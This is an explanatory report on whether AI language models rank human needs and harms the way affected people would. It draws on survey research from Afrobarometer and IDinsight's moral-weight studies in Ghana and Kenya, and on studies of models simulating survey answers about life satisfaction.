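# Do AI systems prioritize human problems the way affected people would?

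## The question and how agreement is measured

This report asks whether AI systems prioritize human problems the way the people who live with them would. In an invented example, a low-income household ranks five problems from most to least urgent as health, jobs, prices, water and climate change, while an AI system ranks them as health, climate change, water, jobs and prices. Such differences matter because donors, clinics and public agencies have begun to consult AI systems about which needs are most urgent, which harms are worst and who should get help first. With aid budgets falling, they have less money to make up for a wrong answer. Researchers in computer science, medicine and political science have each studied parts of the question, but much of their work compares AI systems with people other than those affected.

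### Needs, harms, problems and the people who have them

A need is something a person requires for a decent life, such as food, shelter or company. A harm is a loss or injury that someone suffers. "Problem" is the broadest of these words. In *Polarization over the Priority of Political Problems*, Lauderdale and Blumenau (2023) use it for any type of event that at least some people associate with a bad outcome.

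Which needs are on the list matters as much as how they are ranked. *What Would an LLM Do?* (Le Coz, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested AI systems on homelessness policy and tagged each policy with one or more of the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's ten central capabilities, which include play and affiliation (living with others in mutual respect) as well as life and bodily health. If the list had contained only food, shelter and medicine, no one could have chosen affiliation.

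Affected people are those who live with a problem on the list, such as aid recipients, patients, disabled people and people without housing. The group is not sharply defined. *Overarching Priorities for Health and Care Research in the United Kingdom* counts both patients and carers as people with lived experience, and separates them from professionals. But the peer specialists in the services discussed in *Large Language Models in Peer-Run Community Behavioral Health Services* (2026) are both affected people and staff, because they use their own experience of mental illness to support others.

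The AI systems in question are mostly language models, which answer written requests. Developers first train a model to predict the next piece of text in a vast body of human writing, which *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) estimates would take about 56,000 years to read. They then adjust the model with human feedback. Annotators mark which answers they prefer, and further training makes similar answers more likely. Neither stage requires anyone to ask people without clean water what worries them most. Their words may well be in the training text, but only in proportion to how often they are written down.

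### Prediction, judgment and action

Researchers put three different requests to models, and often treat the answers as interchangeable.

To get a prediction, researchers ask a model what some group would say. *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) uses a typical prompt, which names a country and asks how someone from there would answer a survey question, such as how often in the past year their family went without enough food, medicine they needed, or a cash income. To get a judgment, researchers ask for the model's own ranking. To test action, they give the model something to hand out, such as a budget or a hospital bed, and record who gets it.

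A model can judge a case as people do and still act differently. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) gave 12 models cases in which two patients need the same kidney and one of them has a history of heavy drinking, drug use, smoking or poor diet. On a five-point scale, the models rated that patient's responsibility for the behaviour at 4.43 on average, and the human participants of an earlier study rated it at 4.42. Most of the humans gave the kidney to the other patient, whereas the models mostly chose at random. The humans were acting on deservingness, the judgment that some claimants merit help more than others, often because nobody blames them for their need. Choosing at random is not obviously the worse policy, but nobody could have predicted it from the models' responsibility ratings. The study prompted each model to act as a simulated participant, so the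 random choice could be the model's own or a bad forecast of what a participant would choose.

Like AI models, people don't always make choices that match the values they profess. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, compared the values that ten models and 47 Americans professed on a questionnaire with the values behind their choices in everyday dilemmas. The correlation, which can run from -1 for opposite patterns to 1 for identical ones, was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people.

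Researchers can have a model predict a group's answers in two ways. They can ask it to estimate what percentage of the group would pick each answer, or they can use persona prompting, which tells the model to answer as a person from a given country or with a given income or disability. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) compared both methods with the World Values Survey, a long-running survey of public opinion in dozens of countries. For 37% of the questions, the answer a model gave in persona differed from the one it estimated to be most common in the group. The estimated percentages were closer to the real spread of opinion. So a model that answers poorly as a member of a group may still estimate that group's views fairly accurately.

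Training on human feedback may also make models worse at predicting people. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 models before and after such training on more than 10,000 human decisions. In bargaining, negotiation and other games of several rounds, the versions without the training predicted people better by nearly ten to one. The trained versions did better on one-shot textbook games and lotteries, where people behave more as theory recommends. Games differ too much from surveys of need to assume the same ratio would apply, but a model that has learned what people approve of may still report what a poor household ought to want rather than what it does want.

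### Bad for one person, bad for society, first for government

"Which problem is worst?" is also ambiguous. Lauderdale and Blumenau distinguish three things a respondent might mean by it. The first is how bad a single instance is for the person it happens to (D). The second is how severe the problem is for society (S), which in their simplest version is the number of instances (N) times the badness of each: S = N × D. A murder is far worse than a price rise, for example, but inflation can be the bigger social problem because it affects everyone. The third is how high a priority government should give the problem (G), which also depends on how effective government action would be (E): G = E × S.

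They tested the distinction in January 2023 on 1,763 people in the UK and 2,304 in the US, using 41 problems collected from newspapers. Each respondent saw six random pairs of problems and answered one of three questions about them: which is worse, which is a worse problem in the country, or which the government should put first. The researchers used these choices to estimate a score for every problem on every question, so that they could correlate the scores of different groups.

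| Question | UK and US publics | UK left and right | US liberals and conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which is worse? | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Which is a worse problem in the country? | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| Which should government put first? | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.38 |

Americans on the left and right largely agree about which misfortunes are worst for the person who suffers them, but they disagree when asked about society. US conservatives rank illegal immigration first of 41 problems as a priority for government, while liberals rank it 35th. Much of this disagreement seems to be about facts. American liberals and conservatives disagreed more than the British left and right about how common the problems are. On problems where they disagreed more about frequency, they also tended to be further apart on the social question than on the personal one. The evidence for this explanation is weaker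 than the rest because Lauderdale and Blumenau deliberately never asked the same person about both the severity and the frequency of a given problem.

Anyone comparing people with models has to use the same wording for both. Averaged over the two countries, rising prices rank in the middle of the list as a misfortune for one person and first as a job for government. If residents are asked what government should fix first and a model is asked which problem is worst, their answers will differ even if the two agree about everything. The formula also helps locate a real disagreement. A model might rate the harm of dirty water the same way a family does and still rank the problem low because it underestimates how many families drink it. Better local data would fix that error, but it wouldn't help if the model gives the wrong weight to the suffering itself.

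### Compared with whom?

A study's reference group is the people whose answers researchers use as the standard. The four reference groups are the general public, affected people, frontline workers such as nurses and shelter staff, and experts such as researchers and policy specialists. Lauderdale and Blumenau surveyed the general public.

How closely a model's answers agree with people's priorities can depend on which group of people is used for the comparison. In *Are We Aligned?*, Yamani, Baslyman and Ahmed (2025) had models pick the five most important of twelve values for AI, including fairness, privacy and safety. For the eight most consistent models, the correlation was 0.69 to 0.88 with the ranking by AI practitioners and 0.37 to 0.53 with the ranking by a representative sample of the US public. Neither group represents people whom an AI system has harmed.

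A model can agree with the public without agreeing with affected people, even when the public and affected people tend to agree. For example, if a model's scores correlate at 0.8 with the public's, and the public's correlate at 0.6 with those of affected people, the correlation between the model's scores and those of affected people could be anywhere from 0 to 0.96. Finding out where it lies requires asking affected people directly.

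Professionals are no safer as a substitute for affected people. When the World Bank surveyed its own staff for the 2015 World Development Report, it found that they sometimes misjudged how poor people think. About 42% of staff predicted that most poor people in Nairobi would agree that vaccines are risky because they can cause sterilization, but only 11% of the poor people in the sample agreed. A model that matched the staff perfectly would have made the same mistake. *Patients’, clinicians’ and the research communities’ priorities for treatment research* (Crowe, Fenton and colleagues, 2015) describes a similar problem in medical research, where the treatments that researchers study differ from those that patients and clinicians want studied.

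Affected people are not necessarily the right standard for every purpose. Health economists need a number for how bad each state of ill health is, and they have argued for years about whom to ask for it. According to *Do socio-demographic characteristics and/or health status explain the magnitude of differences*, a study of people with chronic low back pain, the British and Dutch agencies that assess new treatments favour the general public's values, while a Swedish agency prefers patients'. One argument for using the public's values is that the public pays for most health systems. An argument for using patients' values is that patients know what the illness is like, while everyone else has to imagine it. *Whom should we ask?* reviews 82 articles with arguments for one side or the other. A model whose priorities match the public's rather than patients' may therefore be doing what a British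 agency would want, but it is not prioritizing as patients would. A study that uses only the public as its standard cannot detect that difference.

In a participatory evaluation, affected people can write the cases, score the model's replies or help decide what researchers test, as well as supply the answers.

### Putting a number on agreement

Rank correlation measures how closely two orderings of the same items agree, on a scale from -1 to 1. The usual version, Spearman's, starts from the difference between each item's two ranks.

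| Problem | Household's rank | Model's rank | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Jobs | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Prices | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Water | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Climate | 5 | 2 | 9 |

The squares sum to 18. For n items, the formula is 1 - 6 × (sum of squares) / (n × (n² - 1)), which gives 1 - 6 × 18 / (5 × 24) = 0.10. The two orderings are barely related, although both put health first. Kendall's tau, another common measure, compares the order of each pair of items. The household and the model put five of the ten pairs in the same order and five in the opposite order, so tau is 0.

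Whether the shared first place or the low correlation matters more depends on how many programmes the money will pay for. If it will pay for only one, the household and the model agree on which to fund. If it will pay for three, they agree on one and disagree on the other two. Correlations are also unstable for short lists, since swapping two adjacent items in a list of five can change Spearman's coefficient by as much as 0.4.

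Rank correlation doesn't measure how strongly people feel. Differences in mean ratings do, as with the 4.43 and 4.42 for the kidney patients, and the two measures can disagree. Huang and colleagues' models gave higher scores than people did but kept nearly the same order of values. Means can also mislead, because a group split evenly between "not urgent" and "extremely urgent" can have the same mean as a group whose members all find a problem moderately urgent. Scores that compare the full distribution of answers avoid this, but they can produce odd matches. In Liu and colleagues' test, one model's estimates, made with no country named, fitted Mongolia second best of 66 countries and regions, chiefly because Mongolian answers are spread almost evenly over the options.

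A trade-off rate records how much of one good a person or model would give up for another. For example, researchers have asked aid recipients how many cash transfers they would forgo to save one life. Researchers can ask for the rate directly or infer it from choices. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, did both for medical diagnosis. If a missed illness is four times as bad as a false alarm, a consistent decision-maker who must choose should diagnose illness whenever its probability exceeds one in five. Researchers can therefore infer the rate a model is acting on from its probabilities and decisions. The rates that four models reported matched 24% to 58% of their decisions, while the inferred rates matched 61% to 82%. The inferred rates had an advantage because the researchers had fitted them to those decisions, but a model's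 own account of its priorities still looks like poor evidence of what it will do.

We should hardly ever expect perfect agreement (a score of 1) between an AI system and a group, because people in the same group disagree with each other. Human-human agreement, the degree to which one member's answers match another's, is a fairer standard. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) used three experts, who sometimes differed for good reasons, and compared the models' agreement with the experts to the experts' agreement with one another.

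Whether a model's agreement with people looks high or low can depend on what it is compared with. In Le Coz and colleagues' homelessness test, GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, made the same first choice as an expert from South Bend, Indiana, in 60% of the scenarios about that city, but the tau over the full rankings was only 0.10. Agreement between two human experts, from South Bend and Johannesburg, was also low. On ten scenarios tied to no city, they made the same first choice in 40%, with a tau of 0.07. On those scenarios, the model agreed with the South Bend expert more than the Johannesburg expert did. Two experts and ten scenarios are a weak basis for comparison, and neither expert took part as a person without housing.

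Wide disagreement among people also makes it easy for a model to look good against their average. Among the 47 Americans Huang and colleagues studied, correlations between pairs of people's values ranged from -0.79 to 0.98. The models' average choices in the dilemmas correlated at 0.99 with the human average. Such a model fits the group average almost perfectly but hardly fits some members, and the average will hide this if those members are the ones who live with the problem.

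## What affected people say when they are asked

To judge whether an AI system ranks problems as affected people do, researchers need to know how affected people rank them. This is hard to find out because people's answers depend on how researchers ask, and some people object to how the question is framed.

### Open questions and lists

Afrobarometer, a research network that has run surveys in Africa since 1999, asks people to name, in their own words, up to three problems in their country that the government should address. *Most Africans continue to experience economic hardship, despite signs of recovery* (Chingwete, Cumanzala and Kaunda, 2026) reports the answers from 50,961 people interviewed in 38 countries in the 2024/2025 round. Health came first, named by 38% of people, followed by unemployment at 33%. The cost of living, education, roads and water supply tied at 23% each.

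The interviewers also asked what people or their families had gone without in the past year. For each of five necessities, a majority had gone without it at least once. One of the five was cooking fuel (52%), and the other four correspond fairly closely to problems people named.

| Necessity | Went without it at least once | Closest problem | Named it as a priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash income | 79% | Unemployment | 33% |
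| Medical care | 65% | Health | 38% |
| Food | 58% | Food shortage | 14% |
| Clean water | 57% | Water supply | 23% |

Inferring people's priorities from what they lack would rank food much too high. Lauderdale and Blumenau's distinction between a misfortune for one person and a problem for government to solve probably explains part of the gap. Someone whose family has missed meals may still want the government to create jobs, because a wage would pay for food. The figures for going without also include families that ran short only once or twice.

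These averages weight every country equally, so Seychelles, where 15% of people went without food, has as much influence as Nigeria, where 82% did. They also describe each country's general public rather than its poorest people. The two groups overlap heavily in most of the 38 countries, but an answer about water from someone who has never lacked clean water still counts as much as one from someone who often lacks it.

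The priority people give climate change, for example, depends heavily on how the question is asked. Blimpo and Johansson (2025), in *The Economy or Climate?*, examined Afrobarometer's previous round, which covered 39 countries between 2021 and 2023. When people answered in their own words, 77% put an economic concern first and 1% put climate first. When interviewers asked the same people whether the government should address jobs or the environment first, 46% chose jobs and 46% chose the environment.

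Only 23% of respondents put anything other than an economic concern first, so at least 23% must have put an economic concern first and then chosen the environment over jobs. Those answers can be consistent, since someone who worries most about food prices could still care more about polluted rivers than about job creation. But the even split isn't evidence that Africans consider climate change as urgent as the economy.

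Blimpo and Johansson think that open questions come closer to people's real preferences than lists do. Seeing an issue on a list can make it seem more pressing, and people may choose the answer that sounds more responsible. Blimpo and Johansson worry that funders will rely on the wrong figure. The European Investment Bank, for example, justifies its focus on climate partly with a survey in which 88% of African respondents said climate change was already affecting their daily lives, but that figure doesn't show whether they want it dealt with first.

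Open questions have their own bias, though, towards problems that people have a familiar name for. A farmer who has lost a harvest to drought may well answer "food" or "water" rather than "climate". The 1% therefore probably underestimates how much people care about the effects of climate change, even if it is about right for how many think of those effects as "climate".

### Lives against cash in Ghana and Kenya

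Rankings of this kind don't show how much of one benefit people would give up for another. GiveWell, a nonprofit that recommends charities, needs these trade-off rates, which it calls moral weights, to compare a programme that prevents malaria deaths with one that gives poor families money. For years it used the median answer of its own staff. In 2019 it paid IDinsight, a research and advisory organisation, to ask people like those its charities serve about these trade-offs.

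IDinsight interviewed 1,820 adults in poor households in two regions of Ghana and two of Kenya. It chose the households partly by using local leaders' rankings of families by wealth. In *Lessons from Applying Value of Statistical Life and Alternate Methods*, Redfern, Li and colleagues (2024) estimate their average consumption at $329 a year. Fewer than half of the adults could read and write.

The interviewers used two methods. In the first, they described an invented disease that would kill 20 in 1,000 people over ten years, and a medicine or vaccine that would cut the risk to 15 in 1,000. They asked how much the respondent would pay for it, in instalments if necessary. Economists divide the answer by the reduction in risk to get the "value of a statistical life". Adults who understood the questions said they would pay $393 on average, after adjustment for local prices, and dividing by 0.005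 gives about $78,600 per life. The usual method, scaling down values from rich countries, would give a lower figure.

The dollar figure depends heavily on the size of the risk reduction that IDinsight happened to choose, because the calculation assumes that people would pay twice as much for twice the protection, and they offered less than that. People who first heard about a reduction of 10 in 1,000 offered only 48% more than people who first heard about 5 in 1,000. According to GiveWell's *Research on Moral Weights* (2019), people in an earlier pilot offered only about twice as much for a vaccine that was 30 times as effective, which would make the implied value of a life 15 times lower. Only about 34% of respondents in the main survey knew that a risk of 1 in 100 is larger than a risk of 2 in 1,000.

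The second method avoided small probabilities by asking people to decide for their community. In the wording given in IDinsight's *Save a life or receive cash?* (2019), programme A saves six young children and gives $1,000 each to five very poor families, while programme B saves five children and gives the same amount each to a larger number of families. Interviewers raised that number to see how many transfers it took before a person would choose programme B and forgo saving the sixth child. In separate questions, people chose between saving different numbers of lives in different age groups.

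Redfern and colleagues estimated the rates with a model in which a programme's appeal rises in proportion to the lives it saves and the transfers it makes. The ratio of the two effects is the number of transfers valued as much as saving one life. For the whole sample it was 91, with a standard error of 44, so the true rate could plausibly be below 10 or above 170. The two countries' results look very different.

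| | Ghana | Kenya |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a life aged 5–18 (under 5 = 1) | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| Value of a life aged 19–40 | -0.03 | 0.20 |
| Value of a life over 40 | -1.52 | -0.27 |
| $1,000 transfers equal to one young child's life | 200.9 | 14.5 |
| Standard error of that number | 1,352.4 | 67.2 |
| Would accept no number of transfers | 52.1% | 23.8% |

The standard errors on the rates of 200.9 and 14.5 are too large to conclude that Ghanaians value a child's life more than Kenyans do. The difference in refusals is much firmer evidence of a disagreement. Poor understanding doesn't seem to explain it, because the Ghanaian respondents did better than the Kenyans on the probability tests and about as well on the checks built into the choices.

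The negative values arise because many people chose the younger group no matter how many older lives the other programme would save. In interviews, people gave reasons for protecting the young, but nobody argued that older people would be better off dead, so the negative values should not be taken literally either.

The strength of the preference for children depends on the method. Redfern and colleagues found that respondents valued a child under five 1.1 times as much as an adult under 40 when asked what they would pay, but 9 times as much when asked to choose for their community. They think the strong preference is real and that the payment questions miss it. People may instead have two views, one about their own family's money and another about what a community owes its children. Both methods show a preference for children, but a single "recipients' trade-off rate" would hide the large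 difference between the results.

IDinsight's *Measuring people's preferences* nevertheless gives a central value of $65,906 for preventing the death of a child under five. This is the average of the two methods' results, $40,763 and $91,049 (without the adjustment for local prices). It is a reasonable compromise for an organisation that needs a single figure, but it may not match any respondent's own valuation.

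### People who refuse to trade

About 38% of respondents always chose to save the sixth child, even when the alternative was 10,000 cash transfers worth $10 million in total. Another 8% always chose cash, and 54% switched at some point.

Refusals make an average nearly meaningless. In a hypothetical group of ten, six people would accept 20 transfers in place of a life and four would accept no number. The average is 20 if researchers leave out the four, and 4,012 if they count the four as wanting 10,000 transfers, the largest number on offer. If they record the four as accepting no number, there is no average. The median is still 20 with the four included, but only because refusers are a minority. In Ghana they were a majority, so the median respondent there would accept no number of transfers.

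Redfern and colleagues kept the refusers in but used only each person's first three choices, where offers went no higher than 105 transfers. Someone who would have switched at 1,000 therefore looks the same in their model as someone who turned down 10,000. This keeps the estimate finite but ignores how strongly the refusers felt.

The refusers may have had different reasons. In IDinsight's *Beneficiary Profiles* (2019), which draws on 47 long interviews, many people say that life has a value no money can match, or that a child might grow up to support a whole family. Others had doubts about the cash. Patience (a pseudonym), a 49-year-old Ghanaian, expected families to spend it on alcohol and food, and said she would probably waste it herself. Her choice of mosquito nets over cash therefore partly reflects how she expected people to spend the money, not only the value she puts on a life.

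Ali, a 48-year-old night guard in Kenya, preferred cash to mosquito nets because, he said, "Poverty is a disease that is worse than malaria." But when the interviewer described one very sick child and asked whether to save the child or support the rest of the poor family, he chose the child. His 12-year-old daughter had died the year before. Ali's answers make it difficult to say whether his real priority is relieving poverty or saving lives, but they are hardly a sign of confusion, since people in rich countries also tend to care more about an identified victim than a statistical one.

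GiveWell suspected that some people refused because choosing money would make them look callous. In 2025 it paid IDinsight to try again with methods meant to reduce such effects, first in small pilots and then in larger ones in Machakos, Kenya, and Bahraich, India. IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* describes changes including time to think, a warning that people often answer imaginary questions unrealistically, and rewards designed to encourage honest answers. None of the changes made people's preferences more consistent. About a quarter of the Kenyan sample still said that no number of additional cash transfers would make them give up saving one more child's life.

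That is close to the 23.8% of Kenyans who refused in 2019, though that survey covered different counties. The 2025 sample was small. GiveWell's *IDinsight — Updated Beneficiary Preference Research and Pilots (2025)* planned for 100 people per country, which would give a margin of error of about eight percentage points. Still, if people refused mainly to make an impression on the interviewer, at least some of the new methods would probably have reduced refusals.

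Some refusals may not express a deep conviction. When the pilots offered a choice between cash and access to family planning for a young woman who wasn't yet pregnant, nearly everyone refused any amount of cash. Only a quarter consider a child's life beyond price, so it seems unlikely that almost everyone thinks this of contraception. The programme without family planning apparently left the woman with no access to contraception, and respondents may have been rejecting that scenario rather than saying how they value cash against family planning. IDinsight's *Measuring people’s preferences as a case study in shifting power* reports that people engaged better when interviewers asked them what they would pay and guided them in imagining the situation.

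### How well outsiders guess

Well-informed outsiders can misjudge what affected people want, so asking them instead may not avoid these difficulties. GiveWell's staff had thought that poor communities might prefer to save adults, who earn money and look after children. The median staff member valued preventing the death of someone aged five or older 1.8 times as much as preventing the death of a younger child, but people in the survey tended to favor saving younger children.

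The best test of how well outsiders predict affected people's views is *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025), which reports three experiments with 3,249 people in the US and UK. The researchers asked participants whether an AI program should replace public servants in deciding benefit claims if it would be faster but would wrongly reject more people. In the first experiment, 987 Americans rated 36 combinations of speed and error on a scale from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the program). Some answered for themselves. The other claimants answered as they thought a non-claimant would, and the other non-claimants answered as they thought a claimant would.

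Claimants rated the program 5.9 points lower than non-claimants did. Non-claimants who tried to answer as claimants gave ratings that were 6.4 points too high, so on average they anticipated none of the difference. Claimants also misjudged non-claimants' ratings, by 4.8 points.

The second experiment, with 1,462 people in the UK, was a fairer test because it had nearly equal numbers of claimants and non-claimants and paid people for accurate predictions. Non-claimants still overestimated claimants' willingness to use the program by 4.2 points, and the real gap between the groups was 5.7 points. Claimants' predictions about non-claimants were off by 0.9 points, too little to distinguish from zero. Knowing a claimant, having claimed other benefits in the past or expecting to claim soon made no detectable difference to non-claimants' accuracy.

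These are small errors on a 100-point scale, and both groups disliked false rejections. But in both experiments non-claimants erred towards their own view. An agency that set its policy by average public opinion would repeat the error, because most of the public aren't claimants (about four-fifths weren't in the American sample).

The gap between affected people's views and outsiders' views seems to be wider for disability. In *The Disability Paradox* (1999), Albrecht and Devlieger interviewed 153 disabled people, and 54% of those with moderate to serious disabilities described their quality of life as good or excellent. When Iezzoni and colleagues surveyed 714 US doctors for *Physicians' Perceptions of People With Disability and Their Health Care* (2021), 82% said people with significant disability have a worse quality of life than other people.

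The two results can both be true, since a life can be good and still be worse than it would otherwise have been. Someone who imagines becoming disabled tends to think about the loss and not about the years of ordinary life that follow, and a doctor who does the same may place too little value on a disabled patient's survival. But rating disabled people's lives higher doesn't mean giving their needs a lower priority, because someone can be satisfied with life and still urgently want a ramp, a carer or a job.

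Crowe and colleagues found a different kind of mismatch in medical research. Drugs made up 18% of the treatments that British patients and clinicians, working together, most wanted researchers to test, but 37% of the treatments in registered trials without a commercial sponsor and 86% in trials with one. Drug companies can profit from drugs in a way that nobody can from exercise or advice, so the commercial figure may be poor evidence of what researchers believe patients want. The non-commercial figure is better evidence, because those researchers had less reason to favour drugs, yet the share of drugs in their trials was still about twice what patients and clinicians asked for.

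### Whether hardship distorts people's priorities

A common objection to relying on affected people is that they may have learned to want less. Philosophers call such wants adaptive preferences. In *Development as Freedom* (1999), the economist Amartya Sen argued that deprived people often come to terms with their situation to survive, and adjust their desires to what seems possible. If a woman who has never met a girl who finished school doesn't list education among her needs, that is weak evidence that it would do her little good.

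The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes replied in *Disability and Adaptive Preference* (2009) that the charge is often circular when made against disabled people. Critics dismiss disabled people's satisfaction as mere adaptation because they already assume that disability makes life worse, which is the point in dispute. People don't usually dismiss parents' satisfaction with family life as the result of getting used to having children. To justify the charge, critics need evidence other than the fact that people are content with something the critics would hate.

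Many people in these surveys weren't content with how things were. On a ladder from 0 (the worst possible life) to 10 (the best), IDinsight's respondents in Ghana and Kenya placed themselves at 2.8 on average, well below what the researchers had predicted for such a population. In Afrobarometer's survey, 67% of the poorest respondents thought their country was going in the wrong direction, compared with 44% of those who had lacked nothing.

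This doesn't settle the matter, because people can be very dissatisfied and still not mention things that seem out of reach. This kind of adaptation would affect open questions most, since the answers depend on what comes to mind. That is a reason to use lists as well, even though they introduce bias. It is also a reason to ask people who have recently gained something, such as piped water, how they would have ranked it before and how they rank it now.

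Missing information is easier to address. Respondents who misjudge small risks, or who wrongly expect families to waste cash, are making factual mistakes that better information could correct. Redfern and colleagues point out that educated people in rich countries misjudge risks too.

Affected people have the best evidence about one part of Lauderdale and Blumenau's formula, how bad a problem is for the person who has it, but they have no special knowledge of how many others have it or which programme would fix it. Giving them the figures before asking would not be an insult.

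### Whether recipients' answers should bind donors

Even with good evidence of what recipients want, donors still have to decide how far to follow it. GiveWell, one donor organisation, made that decision when it set its weights, which express the value of preventing a death as the number of people whose consumption would have to double for a year to do as much good.

| Source of the weights | Death under age 5 | Death at 5 or older |
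|---|---|---|
| GiveWell staff, August 2019 | 47 | 85 |
| Survey, willingness to pay | 143 | 118 |
| Survey, choices for the community | 318 | 167 |
| GiveWell after the survey, 2019 | 100 | 100 |
| GiveWell, 2020 (malaria deaths) | 117 | 83 |

GiveWell moved towards the recipients' answers but did not go as far as either of them, and it attributes the move partly to other arguments for valuing health. GiveWell (2020) based 60% of its revised age weights on a survey of about 70 of its largest donors, 10% on the earlier views of one staff member, and 30% on a standard count of years of life lost. It included that count partly as a stand-in for the IDinsight survey, whose results were too erratic to use. For example, those results implied that children of seven and eight were worth far more than children of six or nine.

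IDinsight suggests that GiveWell may be "among the world's most democratic private philanthropic foundations". That seems generous, since donors had most of the say over how to weigh age and recipients had theirs only by proxy. It is fairer for the trade-off between lives and income, where the survey helped to double the weight on a young child's life. The money at stake is large, as GiveWell directed $397 million to health and development programmes in 2024.

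GiveWell has said that it would ideally base the weights on the views of the people its programmes affect. It has held back mainly because it doubts the survey. It calls the refusals an extraordinary result without extraordinary evidence, and notes that poor people often pay little for preventive medicine, which is hard to reconcile with a near-infinite value of life. That argument isn't decisive either, since people may forgo a medicine because they doubt it works or have no cash that week.

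Recipients' satisfaction with life seems to depend on money more than their choices between programmes imply. IDinsight saw a sign of this in the 2019 survey, where people with twice the consumption stood 0.4 steps higher on the life-satisfaction ladder and those with a health condition stood 0.3 steps lower. A donor who wants to raise satisfaction might therefore give more cash than recipients ask for. But the ladder measures only the satisfaction of people alive to answer, so it leaves out most of what a child loses by dying.

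Much of the dispute is about why a donor would consult recipients. One possible reason is that recipients know what helps them, in which case their answers are evidence and the donor can discount any that rest on a misunderstanding. But if the donor consults them because they have a right to decide what happens in their own communities, the donor can't set aside a refusal to make trade-offs just because it is hard to include in a calculation.

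Respect for autonomy is the strongest reason to defer to people when they are choosing for themselves, as when they say what they would pay to reduce their own risk of death. It is a weaker reason when they are choosing for others. Children under five can't state a preference, and the adults over 40 in these villages never agreed to let their neighbours decide how much their lives were worth.

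## Whether models can predict what people report

Asking affected people what they want is slow and expensive. Afrobarometer's latest round took nearly 51,000 interviews. A model that could predict people's answers would be far cheaper, so researchers have tested models on surveys that people have already answered.

### How a simulated survey works

To simulate a survey, researchers start with a real one. They turn each respondent's answers about age, income, health, country and so on into a short written profile, leaving out the answer they want the model to predict. Then they give the model each profile with the unanswered question and record its reply.

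Researchers score predictions differently depending on what the model produces. If it predicts a number for each person, they usually average the size of its errors, where a prediction of 7 for someone who answered 4 is an error of 3. If it picks one option for each person, they count how often it was right. If it estimates what percentage of a group chose each option, they measure how far its estimates are from the real percentages.

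GlobalOpinionQA (2023), an early dataset for such tests, contains 2,556 questions from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center's international polls. It breaks the answers down only by country, so it can't show whether a model predicts the answers of a country's poor as accurately as those of its rich.

### Life satisfaction in 64 countries

Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating human well-being with large language models*, had four models predict people's life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10. They gave the models profiles of 1,000 people drawn at random from each of 64 countries in the 2017–2022 round of the World Values Survey. The profiles covered 46 topics, including whether the person had gone without food, medicine or shelter and how much freedom they felt they had. The models were GPT-4o mini (OpenAI), Claude 3.5 Haiku (Anthropic), Llama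 3.3 70B (Meta) and Gemma 3 27B (Google), all much weaker than the best models of late 2026.

The reference group is each country's general public, but it includes many affected people. When a profile describes someone who is ill or out of work, the correct answer is the one that person gave.

GPT and Llama did best, with an average error of 1.57 points, and Gemma did worst, at 1.80. A simple statistical formula, fitted to 80% of the sample and tested on the rest, had an average error of 1.37. The comparison favours the formula, because it was fitted to tens of thousands of real life-satisfaction scores and the models were given none. A gap of 0.2 points is therefore not bad for the two best models. But the models made their largest errors on people who rated their lives at 4 or below, the people a donor would most want to find. The formula had the same weakness to a lesser degree.

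The models overestimated life satisfaction in sub-Saharan Africa, especially in Ethiopia, Zimbabwe, Nigeria and Kenya, and tended to underestimate it in Latin America. After the researchers adjusted for people's circumstances, GPT and Llama were most accurate in the Netherlands and least accurate in Ethiopia. Errors were generally smaller in countries with higher incomes and more internet users.

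Pataranutaporn and colleagues blame training text that comes mostly from rich countries. That is probably part of the explanation, but it doesn't fit every case. Myanmar was one of the countries where predictions were accurate, Claude did best in Malaysia, and Gemma did best in Iraq and worst in Mexico. Gemma's results may have a simpler cause, which is that its predictions were too low overall. According to an earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025), they averaged 6.0 when the real average was 7.0. A model that guesses low will look accurate where people are dissatisfied, regardless of how much of its training text is about them.

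The clearest numerical comparison concerns country effects, the researchers' term for the difference in life satisfaction between people in a country and Americans with the same income, health, employment and other recorded circumstances.

| | Lowest country effect | Highest country effect | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's own answers | -2.1 | +1.0 | 3.1 |
| Models' predictions (typical) | -0.5 | +0.5 | 1.0 |
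| Llama's predictions | -0.2 | +0.2 | 0.4 |

In the country that scores lowest after accounting for circumstances, people rate their lives 2.1 points below comparable Americans, but the models typically estimated even the largest gaps at about half a point. Although every profile named the country, the models reproduced roughly a third of the real range between countries, and Llama reproduced about an eighth.

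It is reasonable for predictions to stay somewhat closer to the average than real answers do, because a profile leaves out most of what happens in a person's life. This could explain why the models' predictions had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of only 1.1 to 1.4, compared with 2.3 for the real scores. But it can't explain the country effects, because if the predictions for Ethiopians were merely cautious, the errors would cancel out across 1,000 people and the average would be right.

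### Which hardships get the wrong weight

Pataranutaporn and colleagues made the same comparison for people's circumstances. They estimated how much life satisfaction rises or falls with each one when the others stay the same, first from people's own answers and then from the models' predictions.

| Circumstance | In people's own answers | In the models' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | Satisfaction is lower | Lower by too much |
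| Poor health | Satisfaction is lower | Lower by too much |
| Higher income | Satisfaction rises steeply | Rises too little |
| More freedom | Satisfaction rises strongly | Rises too little |
| More education | Satisfaction changes little | Rises strongly (except for Claude) |

Each estimate roughly measures how bad a problem is for the person who has it, the first of the three quantities that Lauderdale and Blumenau distinguish. Anyone who ranked problems by the models' estimates would put unemployment and illness too high, and low income and lack of freedom too low. For example, a donor choosing between a training course and a cash grant would probably favour the course too much, because most of the models overstate the benefits of education and all of them understate those of income.

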